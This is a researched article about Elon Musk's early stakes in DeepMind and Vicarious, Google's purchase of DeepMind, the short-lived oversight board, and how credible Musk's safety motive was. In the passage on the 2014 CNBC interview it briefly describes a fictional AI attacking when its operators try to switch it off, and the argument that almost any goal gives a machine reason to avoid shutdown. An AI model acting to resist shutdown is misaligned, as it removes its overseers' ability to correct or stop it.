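# Elon Musk's early stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious, and his later gifts for AI safety

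## DeepMind and Musk's investment in it, 2010 to 2013

Before 2015 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, bought shares in two start-ups that hoped to build human-level artificial intelligence, DeepMind in London and Vicarious in California. He later said he invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to earn a return. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Musk later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He also gave about $38 million to OpenAI, the laboratory he co-founded to compete with Google, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026).

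### A company without a product

DeepMind's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. In 2010 this was a fringe aim. After half a century of work, the field had built nothing remotely close to a human brain, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race. In 2012, a program that picked out cats on YouTube with 16 percent accuracy still counted as a breakthrough. One prominent AI researcher told DeepMind's founder that his plan was "just nonsense", according to *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a Blockworks newsletter piece that draws on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about the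 company.

Demis Hassabis started DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He was a 34-year-old neuroscientist who had been the world's second-best chess player in his age group and had programmed a best-selling computer game as a teenager. The founders planned to combine deep learning, in which neural networks learn skills from large amounts of data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its score by trial and error. By 2013 they were testing this on old Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders. The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, but not the rules. Hassabis had no product in mind that might repay an investor.

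The three founders also knew people who feared what they were trying to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leader of the Rationalist community, introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who had co-founded PayPal. Hassabis told the Times that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to use chess, which Thiel loved, as his "unique hook". At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis found Thiel at a conference of AI enthusiasts, talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day.

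Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million, roughly $2.25 million. According to Mallaby, this bought about half of DeepMind, a terrible price for the founders, who had no better option. The other early backer, a British angel investor named David Gammon, committed only after Hassabis and Suleyman had pitched to his wife and three sons and the family had voted yes.

More investors joined in later rounds. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, has often been described in print as a founding backer. He corrected this in a discussion thread, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that he stayed out of the first round and that his fund joined the second and third (Series B and Series C) and ended with about 1 percent. LittleSis, a database of business and political ties, also lists the venture firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister among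 the owners.

Raising money was still hard even with these people on board. Hassabis was counting on $65 million from the Series C. The round was nearly complete when Founders Fund went back on a promise of $10 million. He found a replacement at the last moment, when DeepMind was close to missing payroll.

### Lunch at the rocket factory

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's Founders Fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory in Hawthorne, California, where the two talked in the canteen.

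The best-known account of that talk is in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023). Musk explained that he was building rockets for Mars so that human consciousness might survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list of threats, since machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then concluded that Hassabis might be right. He "promptly" invested $5 million in DeepMind, which Isaacson describes as a way to monitor the company's work.

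Metz and colleagues describe the same setting and the same silence, but their version of Hassabis's remark is sharper. He said Musk's plan for Mars would work as long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. They write that Musk had not thought of that danger and soon invested to be closer to the creation of the technology. Being "closer" to a technology is a vaguer purpose than monitoring it, and could reflect curiosity or ambition as easily as alarm.

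Mallaby favours ambition as Musk's motive. In his version, Hassabis says that an AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk to Mars, and Musk answers, after a long pause, "I think I want to do AI, too." Mallaby then goes straight to Musk's attempt to buy the whole company at the end of 2013, which he attributes to a wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Mallaby was speaking off the cuff to an audience and left out the $5 million, so the quotation is weak evidence. But he had interviewed Hassabis at length, and he did not conclude that Musk acted mainly from fear.

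These accounts may rest on one person's memory. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit ("Elon and I hit it off right away") but does not quote Musk on the lunch, although he had long conversations with him too. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 people and do not attribute the exchange to any of them, though they quote Hassabis on other events of those years.

Musk's account of the meeting has little detail. In the first complaint in *Musk v. Altman* (2024), his lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers wrote that Hassabis "emphasized the potential dangers" of AI at the SpaceX meeting and that Musk grew increasingly concerned afterwards. That passage mentions neither Mars nor the investment. The complaint may not be an independent recollection, because a little further on the lawyers quote Musk as warning Google's Larry Page in words that match Isaacson's paraphrase of the argument almost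 letter for letter.

There is also some doubt about whether Musk got his worry about AI from Hassabis. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), citing a Vanity Fair profile, reported that by then Musk was giving rogue AI as one of his reasons for settling other planets, which would serve as a "bolt-hole". He may have taken the worry from Hassabis and added it to his case for Mars. He may equally have held it before the lunch, in which case the story of the stunned silence has been exaggerated in retelling. It is well supported that the meeting took place and that the danger of AI came up, but there is much less evidence that it changed Musk's mind on the spot.

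### What Musk bought

The size of the stake is on record because UK companies file an annual return with Companies House, the public register. *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a Business Insider article reprinted by Pulse, uses one of DeepMind's returns to list the main holdings at the time of the sale to Google. The percentages below are calculated from the article's share counts.

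| Holder | Shares | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk Revocable Trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton (AI researcher) | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| All others | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% |

Founders Fund's stake in DeepMind had fallen from about half to just over a quarter because each new funding round diluted it. It still held more than any single founder, but less than the three founders combined. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* called both Founders Fund and Musk's trust "small investors", but this was true only of Musk's trust.

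Isaacson's figure of $5 million fits this count well. Divided by 505,051 shares, it comes to $9.90 a share, to within a hundredth of a cent. A price one cent higher or lower would have changed the number of shares by about 500, so the holding looks like a single purchase for a round sum. This doesn't prove that the sum was $5 million, since $2.5 million at $4.95 a share would buy the same number of shares, but it is what one would expect if Isaacson is right.

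The date of Musk's investment is harder to establish. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists no issue of new shares between 12 March 2012 and 28 March 2013. Metz and colleagues place the meeting with Musk about two years after Hassabis approached Thiel in mid-2010, so around mid-2012, within that gap. Musk therefore either bought existing shares from another holder or waited most of a year to invest, and "promptly" is too strong.

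The price also suggests that Musk invested in 2013. At $9.90 a share, the whole company was worth about $162 million, compared with roughly $5 million when Thiel's fund bought in. That increase is more plausible in 2013, when Hassabis was trying to raise $65 million, than in early 2012. DeepMind issued shares on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December 2013. Its last annual return before the sale listed the shareholders as of 23 September, so if Business Insider worked from that return, Musk had his shares by then, and any he bought from the company in 2013 were issued in March, April or June. He most likely bought them in the Series C, but neither Isaacson nor the Times names the round.

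Metz and colleagues report that Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run himself, and that he broke it for DeepMind.

### What three percent could and could not do

Musk's 3.1 percent stake was too small to control the company or, by itself, to block its sale. Under British company law, holders of 5 percent of the votes can make the directors call a shareholders' meeting, and holders of more than 25 percent can defeat a special resolution, which a company needs to change its constitution. A bidder who wins 90 percent of the shares it bids for can compel the remaining holders to sell. Counting one vote per share, Founders Fund could have blocked a special resolution alone, while Musk's stake was below all three thresholds.

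Musk had a right to DeepMind's annual accounts and a vote at general meetings. These rights gave him little information about its research, because DeepMind filed the short, unaudited accounts that the law allows small companies, and a balance sheet would not have shown how fast the Atari program was learning. Investors in private companies often negotiate for more, such as regular reports or an observer's place at board meetings, but no such terms appear in published reports of Musk's purchase. His stake was probably more useful informally, because it gave Hassabis a reason to take his calls.

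Musk had no seat on DeepMind's board. The Companies House register lists every director with dates, and he is not among them. A small holding did not rule out a seat, since Tallinn was a director from December 2011 until the sale, and his stake ended at about a third the size of Musk's. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, a friend of Musk's, sat on the board from February 2011, so Musk may have had an informal connection to the board through him.

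A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders "always held a board majority". The register shows that they did not always hold a majority of the seats. Hassabis was one of three directors for most of 2011, and from June 2013 the founders were three of six. They may have had weighted votes, which British companies can grant. Either way, an investor who wanted a say over how DeepMind handled a dangerous technology had to persuade other people, because his shares did not give him the power to decide.

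### An investment, not a grant

Musk held his DeepMind shares through the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, which was a personal trust, not a charity. Americans commonly use revocable trusts to hold personal property. The person who creates one can change or cancel it at any time, and the tax authorities treat its assets as his own. Musk received shares for his money and was entitled to whatever they fetched, so his stake was an investment rather than a donation, even if he cared little about the profit and bought the shares to watch the company.

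Musk's channels for charitable giving include the Musk Foundation, a private foundation legally separate from his personal investments. A single donor or family usually funds a private foundation and can choose its grants by appointing its directors, but cannot take money back out for their own benefit. US law requires such a foundation to distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets a year and to name its grant recipients in a public tax return.

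A donor-advised fund is an account inside a public charity, which legally owns the money once the donor pays it in. The donor takes the tax deduction then and can later recommend grants, which the charity nearly always approves but can refuse. Because the charity makes the payment, it lists the grant on its own tax return and doesn't have to name the donor who recommended it.

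## The sale of DeepMind to Google, 2013 to 2015

Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the lunch at SpaceX, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's chief executive and a friend of more than ten years whose house in Palo Alto he often stayed at. In the first complaint in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyers also say that he discussed DeepMind with Page. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Musk bragged to Page about his investment, and this may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Page also saw a demonstration of the Atari program, and Metz and colleagues give this as the reason he wanted DeepMind. Musk had invested to keep an eye on DeepMind, and he later tried to stop the sale that his talk with Page may have helped bring about.

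### From a birthday party to an offer

In Mallaby's account, Page approached Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in June 2013, and talks in California followed. Metz and colleagues date Google's interest earlier, citing three people familiar with the matter who said that Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. Both accounts can be true if Google was interested for some months before Page raised it in person. But serious negotiations in 2012 seem unlikely, because Hassabis was still trying to expand.

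That winter, DeepMind bid to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students, who had trained a neural network to recognise common objects with surprising accuracy and were offering themselves to the highest bidder. DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the auction while the Chinese company Baidu was still bidding, and Google won at $44 million, almost $15 million for each of the three.

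Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, competition for researchers convinced him he had to sell. He was also short of money. According to *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. That would explain why Founders Fund backed out of the Series C.

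The reviewer adds that Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. He chose Google mainly for its computing power, which DeepMind needed in large amounts to train neural networks. Google could credibly promise enough, whereas an independent DeepMind would have had to pay for it out of each new funding round.

Facebook made a rival offer. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was willing to pay the founders more than Google would but refused their conditions on how the technology could be used. *Book review* instead reports that the founders turned Facebook down because Hassabis talked to Zuckerberg and concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons are plausible, and both flatter the sellers by suggesting that they turned down money on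 principle.

Google had Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, inspect DeepMind's code. DeepMind had no sales or customers, which a buyer would normally study, so its code and the people who wrote it were most of what Google could check.

### The price

Google worked out a price for DeepMind by estimating that it had 30 to 40 engineers and valuing each at about $10 million, for a total of $300 million to $400 million. Technology companies often value a small start-up this way when they mainly want its staff.

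The founders asked for roughly double. Their case was reasonable, because a price per engineer ignored the value of the Atari program and the chance that DeepMind would reach AGI. At the price per person Google had paid for Hinton and his students at auction, the same 30 to 40 people would also have cost more, between $440 million and $590 million. And because Facebook was interested, Google could lose the company by offering too little.

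The founders were in a weak bargaining position because they had no good alternative to selling. Suleyman cited DeepMind's billionaire backers in the talks, implying that the company did not have to sell. He has since admitted that these backers "didn't really have our backs". Thiel and Musk were the best-known billionaires among the shareholders, but Thiel's fund had just let DeepMind down, and Musk held only about 3 percent. Musk's name may have helped in the bargaining, but Suleyman's remark suggests that the founders were not counting on his money.

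Google did not announce what it paid. Press reports in January 2014 put the price at $400 million or at more than $500 million. Later that year 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, a post about an MIT Technology Review profile, put it above $600 million. Metz and colleagues give $650 million, which is the best-supported figure. It comes from a history based on many interviews, lies within the range one gets by doubling Google's valuation, and agrees with the £400 million in City AM's headline, which was worth about $660 million at the time. The $400 million figure may come from confusing pounds with dollars, or it may be Google's opening valuation, since 40 people at $10 million each come to exactly that sum.

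If Google paid $650 million and all shares ranked equally, Musk's stake brought him about $20 million, four times the $5 million that Isaacson says he invested. At $400 million, he would still have more than doubled his money, probably in less than a year. Metz and colleagues write that he came out ahead financially but was unhappy. The profit does not contradict his stated motive, because he tried to prevent the sale.

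### The founders' conditions

The founders also required that, after the sale, DeepMind stay in London, nobody use its technology for military purposes, and an oversight board supervise any AGI the company built. Metz and colleagues describe the board as independent and made up of technologists and ethicists. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board.

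The ban on military use had practical relevance. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone. One was Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. Writing within two weeks of the announcement, they could not tell whether the ethics board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also said Google might simply want DeepMind to improve its search engine.

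Google's acceptance of the conditions had some value, since Facebook had refused them. But it is unclear whether the board could halt a project, which would have limited Google's control of its own subsidiary, or could only advise, which would have left it dependent on Google's goodwill. According to Isaacson, Page agreed that Musk would be a member.

### Musk and Nosek's attempt to stop the sale

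Although Musk had a stake in DeepMind, he heard about Google's plans only at the end of 2013, about six months after Page had approached Hassabis at Musk's party. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund was better placed to know, because he sat on DeepMind's board. Musk and Nosek tried to raise the money for a rival bid.

They made their last appeal during a party in Los Angeles, when the two men went into an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson. They did not persuade Hassabis, and news of Google's purchase came out in January 2014.

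It is doubtful that Musk ever had a complete offer. Isaacson describes an effort to find financing but mentions no price or committed investor. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes of a "bid" that DeepMind spurned, but the reviewer complains that Mallaby says little about why. The reviewer suggests that it looked questionable whether Musk could raise enough money without Thiel, and notes that sources conflict on whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more autonomy.

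The bid probably failed for lack of money. Besides the purchase price, a new owner would have had to pay for researchers and computers for years without a product to sell. Google could cover that from its search profits. Musk's wealth was mostly in shares of Tesla and SpaceX, and Nosek's firm had already backed out. As the reviewer points out, OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough as independent companies, so the bid was perhaps less hopeless than it looked. But Hassabis already had a firm offer from Google.

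He may also have doubted that Musk would be a safer owner than Page. Musk objected to Page controlling AI, but a successful bid could have put Musk in control instead. Mallaby writes that Musk tried to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", was still bitter a year later, and did not want anyone else to build AI if he could not. Isaacson gives more weight to Musk's alarm at Page, who had dismissed his warnings. That account depends partly on when Page called Musk a "speciesist". Isaacson places the remark at the 2013 birthday party, but Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015, long after the sale.

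Musk's lawyers have described the episode in two complaints. In the first, filed in a California state court in February 2024, they wrote that Musk and Nosek tried to assemble funding "to buy DeepMind", and mentioned the hour-long call. They wrote that Musk feared the technology would end up with someone who took its power lightly and could hide it behind closed doors. They introduced Nosek as a co-founder of PayPal without mentioning his seat on DeepMind's board, and their account left out that Musk was a shareholder who stood to profit from the sale.

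The second, much shorter version is in the federal complaint in *Musk v. Altman* of August 2024. Musk's lawyers wrote only that he "tried to stop the sale", leaving out Nosek, the call and any plan to buy the company. Musk therefore appears only as an opponent of Google's control, although he also wanted to own DeepMind. The lawyers added that he was well known for opposing closed technology, since SpaceX holds almost no patents and Tesla lets others use its own. Neither example is strong evidence. Tesla opened its patents in June 2014, months after the sale, and a company that does not file patents may be keeping its methods secret, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly.

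### One meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale was announced. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, write that it took place in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk, Page and Hassabis attended, along with Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Isaacson mentions "a few others" without naming them. Of the five named participants, three worked for Google or its subsidiary, and none was an ethicist.

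Musk concluded that the board was "basically bullshit", in Isaacson's paraphrase, and it never met again. Isaacson writes that Musk then began to hold dinners about countering Google and promoting AI safety, and that he reached out to President Obama. This order cannot be right if the board met in August, because Isaacson dates the meeting with Obama to May 2015. Musk was already looking for other ways to influence AI before the board met, so its failure did not start his campaign, though it may have confirmed his distrust of Google.

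Hassabis was angry about the meeting for a different reason. According to a passage from Mallaby quoted in *Book review*, he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross him". Musk co-founded OpenAI later that year, and Hoffman joined its board. The two complaints are compatible, because the oversight board gave Musk no power over DeepMind, but he probably learned more about the company's research from it than he had as a shareholder. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes an email Musk wrote six months after the meeting, in which he said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

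Google therefore had an obvious reason not to convene the same board again. In spring 2016 DeepMind still had an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, according to an article quoted by the blogger pbokelly (2016). Hassabis said the members' names would probably come out "shortly" and that he wanted to set up an external board shared by several companies. His description doesn't fit the group at SpaceX very well, so he may have meant a separate body.

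The founders next sought more independence for DeepMind in talks with Google that they called Project Mario, but the company remained part of Google.

Hassabis stopped running the unit day to day in August 2026 and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The change was part of a reorganisation that moved Google's AI decision-making from London to Silicon Valley, according to 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on the Financial Times.

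## Vicarious, and what Musk said his investments were for, 2014 to 2017

Musk's shareholding in DeepMind ended in January 2014, when Google bought the company. By March, the press was reporting that he had invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco Bay Area start-up that also hoped to build software that could think and learn like a person. In June, a television presenter asked him about Vicarious, and he gave the explanation for both investments that journalists have repeated since.

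### A different route to the same goal

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010, the same year DeepMind started. Phoenix had run a small software company and then been an "entrepreneur in residence" at Founders Fund, someone a venture firm takes in while they plan their next company. George, an electrical engineer who had turned to studying the brain, had co-founded Numenta in 2005, which tried to turn theories of the brain into software. Founders Fund was among the firms that put $20 million into Vicarious in 2012, according to Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming*. Thiel's firm had thus backed both companies before Musk did.

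Vicarious's vision model, the Recursive Cortical Network, stored a description of how each object is put together, whereas most neural networks learned to label pictures by adjusting themselves over very many examples. Its lowest layer represented short pieces of outline, higher layers combined these into corners and curves, and the top layer represented whole letters or objects. Links between neighbouring pieces let an outline stretch or bend without breaking. To read an image, the program searched for the set of letters that best accounted for all the outlines in it, even where one letter covered part of another. Vicarious said that building in such assumptions from neuroscience cut the training data it needed by orders of magnitude (Tobe, 2014, *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious*).

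In October 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. It reported solving 90 percent of those used by Google, Yahoo and PayPal. A CAPTCHA is considered flawed if a program gets past it even 1 percent of the time, because the program can easily keep trying. Phoenix said that deep neural networks relied on "brute force", meaning huge amounts of data and computing power, and that his software needed very little of either. That criticism applied to DeepMind's Atari program, which was a deep neural network. Reading letters was a favourable test for Phoenix's software, though, because a letter is little more than its outline.

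Phoenix's ambitions went well beyond recognizing letters. In a Fortune profile, *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015), he spoke of robots that would clean up the Fukushima reactor, treat Ebola patients and build infrastructure on Mars. By then the software could also "imagine" shapes, such as clouds that looked like animals.

### An unknown stake in a company that Alphabet later bought

Vicarious raised $40 million in March 2014 from investors including Mark Zuckerberg, the actor Ashton Kutcher and the venture firm Formation 8. Several news reports also called Musk a lead investor, but Phoenix declined to tell Entrepreneur whether Musk was involved. Musk confirmed the investment in June.

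Nobody has published the size of Musk's stake in Vicarious. He shared the $40 million round with at least three other investors, so he put in less than that. DeepMind had to file a public list of its shareholders in Britain, but private American companies like Vicarious do not. In November 2014 the venture arm of ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots, invested another $12 million. This brought the total raised to $72 million, which matches the sum of the known rounds.

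Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 through Intrinsic, a subsidiary that makes software for industrial robots. Intrinsic announced that it had agreed to acquire "the business of Vicarious". The American Bazaar dates the purchase to April 2022 and says that Intrinsic did not disclose the price and that Vicarious had raised about $250 million by then. Before the sale, Vicarious had become a robotics business that supplied robots as a service. Phoenix went to Intrinsic with a group of engineers, while George and a smaller team joined DeepMind.

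Alphabet ended up with both companies that Musk said he had invested in so he could watch AI. It is not publicly known whether he still held Vicarious shares in 2022, or whether he made or lost money on them.

### The CNBC interview

Musk appeared on the business channel CNBC on 17 June 2014, a date taken from *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014), an Entrepreneur article published the next day. He had been saying that he invested in little apart from his own companies when a presenter pointed out that he had just put money into Vicarious and asked what the company was.

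Musk confirmed that he had invested in Vicarious and added, without prompting, that he had also owned part of DeepMind before Google acquired it. He said "it's not from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return", and that he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". According to the transcript in Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites 'Terminator' As A Reason To "Keep An Eye On" Artificial Intelligence*, he began this answer with "mostly". That leaves room for other reasons, though one word in unrehearsed speech is weak evidence.

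Musk then said that AI might be dangerous. When Kelly Evans, another presenter, asked how, he mentioned films like "Terminator", in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. She asked what dangers he saw that he could do something about, and he answered, "I don't know." So in June 2014 he had a reason to watch the technology, but no plan for responding if he saw something alarming.

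His choice of film annoyed some people who already worried about AI. They complained online that "Terminator" makes the danger look like malice, and that intelligent listeners who reject the idea of an evil computer will reject the real argument with it. One man said he had thought anyone who feared AI was a "loony" until he read about the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys everything else in the process. Others defended the comparison. They pointed out that Skynet never gloats or acts out of spite, and that it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. This is close to the serious argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Musk's own explanation supports the defenders, because he went on to say that the people who built the AI in the film had not expected what it did.

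Evans finally suggested that people could escape to Mars. "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," Musk replied. Metz and colleagues, and Mallaby, attribute almost the same remark to Hassabis at the SpaceX factory in 2012. Their version of that conversation is more believable because Musk was using the argument within about two years of the lunch, long before either account appeared. He did not credit Hassabis. He gave a similar answer to another interviewer, quoted in Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, saying that an apocalypse would more likely than not follow people from Earth. Yet by 2017 he was presenting Mars as a refuge from AI, so he either changed his mind or used whichever version suited the occasion.

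### From "keep an eye" to "more visibility"

Musk's warnings grew stronger that autumn. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In November a comment under his name appeared, and soon disappeared, beneath a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers discuss each other's essays.

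Musk's original text is gone and survives only in copies. The fullest copy is in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, which also included a screenshot that a Reddit user had circulated. Musk wrote that progress in artificial general intelligence was incredibly fast, and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could not imagine its speed. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. He also wrote that he was normally very much in favour of technology and had "never raised this issue until recent months".

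*Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum thread from the same week, omits that last remark but otherwise differs by only a few words. Both versions include the sentence about DeepMind, as does International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. Musk's spokesperson told the news site Mashable that Musk had written the comment in an email not meant for publication. It is therefore genuine, though one person in the thread suspected an impostor, partly because "10 years at most" sounded too crude for Musk. Because he wrote it privately, it is better evidence of what he believed than a television interview.

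He was also less critical of the AI companies in this email than he was later. He wrote that the leading ones recognised the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety", but that it remained to be seen whether they could control what they built. Fifteen months later he wrote to a co-founder of OpenAI about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk told Vanity Fair in 2017 that his DeepMind stake "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). He said most people did not notice the acceleration because they saw no robots in daily life except perhaps a Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2014 he had described what he wanted from the shares, and his 2017 claim that he had got it needs separate evidence.

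### Testing the stated motive

Musk first gave this motive in public in June 2014, about five months after Google's purchase of DeepMind became news. No earlier public statement has come to light, and his own remark in the Edge email suggests there was none. The gap is a reason for caution, because someone who had lost DeepMind to Google might remember an investment as more far-sighted than it had been.

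Later accounts do not provide independent evidence of why Musk invested. Fortune wrote in April 2017 that worry about AI drove him to invest, but it was relying on the CNBC interview. Isaacson wrote in 2023 that the $5 million was a way to monitor DeepMind, but he may have been relying on what Musk told him years afterwards.

The Vicarious investment supports Musk's explanation better than the DeepMind one does. He explained it about three months after the funding round, when he presumably still held the shares and could not know how things would turn out. He had lost his stake in DeepMind in January and bought into Vicarious by March, as one would expect of someone who wanted to keep watching the field. The two companies also disagreed about method, so a person who held shares in both could follow rival approaches while nobody knew which would work.

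At a price of $650 million for DeepMind, Musk's 3.1 percent holding brought him about $20 million, a profit of about $15 million. The true sum may have been a little lower. Pulse notes that the founders may have held options, which are rights to buy more shares, and that any options people exercised in the sale would have spread the price over more shares. If options had increased the number of shares by a tenth, for example, Musk would have received about $18 million.

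A profit of $15 million neither supports nor refutes the stated motive, because Google would have paid the same price per share to an investor who cared only about safety as to one who cared only about money. Only choices on which the two would have differed can distinguish them. The best example is Musk's attempt to stop the sale, since an investor who wanted a return would have welcomed Google's offer.

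The profit was also small for him. He was already a billionaire, so $15 million was at most 1.5 percent of his fortune. This makes it easy to believe that he was not after the money, but it also means he gave up nothing by saying so. A participant in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* met the same problem when he considered testing Musk's sincerity with a bet. He reasoned that an extra dollar was worth almost nothing to Musk, so even a large wager would reveal little about what Musk believed.

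All this makes it likely that profit was not Musk's main aim, but it is much weaker evidence that safety was. People also keep an eye on a technology out of curiosity or because they hope to compete, and Mallaby's account of the lunch, in which Musk says he wants to "do AI, too", points towards competition. Musk also had a business reason. In 2014 Tesla was developing its first driver-assistance system, which depended on machine vision, the field Vicarious worked in. There is no evidence that he used one company to help the other, but his denial on CNBC covered only the return on the shares, and an investor can also gain from what he learns.

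### What the stakes let him see

Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, gave the strongest testimony that Musk had real access to the company. Responding in November 2024 to the court's release of old emails between Musk and OpenAI's leaders, he wrote, "We opened our labs to all these people, especially Elon," and accused them of abusing that openness, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024).

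De Freitas was angry and gave no dates, but he had little reason to exaggerate how much DeepMind had shown to a future rival. His remark supports Musk's claim to "more visibility", but does not show that Musk got it through his shares. "All these people" seems to include OpenAI's founders in general, who do not appear among DeepMind's main shareholders, so DeepMind was apparently willing to receive prominent visitors whether or not they had invested. Musk was also a celebrated engineer and a friend of Larry Page. He is known to have heard DeepMind's plans in detail only once, at the August 2015 oversight board meeting that *Book review* describes, well after he had sold his shares.

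Musk's DeepMind shares probably mattered most in 2013, when few outsiders were paying attention to the company. There is no evidence that he had any access to Vicarious. He may have visited its offices and read its reports, but when CNBC asked him what the company was, he talked about something else.

It is also unclear how well Musk understood what he saw. De Freitas called most of what the emails said about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", although he too was defending his own side. In the 2014 thread, one participant with a background in AI gave Musk's forecast no special weight, arguing that sitting in on demonstrations and chatting with chief executives does not make anyone an expert. Another asked whether DeepMind was doing something that outsiders did not know about. Someone replied by naming only work that DeepMind had already published, including its Neural Turing Machine, a neural network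 that can read and write to a separate memory. Someone else guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder who expected AGI much sooner than most researchers did. If so, Musk had learned Legg's opinion, which he could have heard without investing.

No AI catastrophe had happened by November 2019 or November 2024, when the five and ten years in Musk's forecast ran out. He was more accurate about the speed of AI progress, which he said he had learned about from DeepMind. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade before many experts had expected a machine to do so.

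### Paying for the thing one fears

Within days of the CNBC interview, some people who shared Musk's worry objected to his solution. They argued that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, not safety engineering, and that if this research was dangerous, funding it would bring the danger closer regardless of the investor's intentions. One critic said, "Good intentions don't leak value into the consequences of your acts." He also doubted that investing would help Musk monitor AI development, unless the companies told their investors things they kept from everyone else.

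The strength of this point depends on what Musk's money changed. If he bought his shares from another holder, DeepMind received nothing. If he bought new ones in the Series C, as seems more likely, he supplied about 8 percent of what Hassabis hoped to raise, at a time when the company was short of cash. That would be a real contribution, but a tiny one next to what followed. Under Google the staff grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500, and DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015 alone, according to Pulse. Musk's whole investment would have covered about three weeks of that loss. His money probably changed even less at Vicarious, because several other billionaires were willing to invest.

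Musk may have sped up DeepMind more by talking about his investment than by providing the money. If his bragging to Page helped prompt Google's purchase, he helped connect DeepMind with one of the few companies able to pay for computing on the scale it needed. The critics of 2014 did not make this point, which is a more serious form of their complaint but also less certain, because Facebook was pursuing DeepMind too and might have bought it if Google had not.

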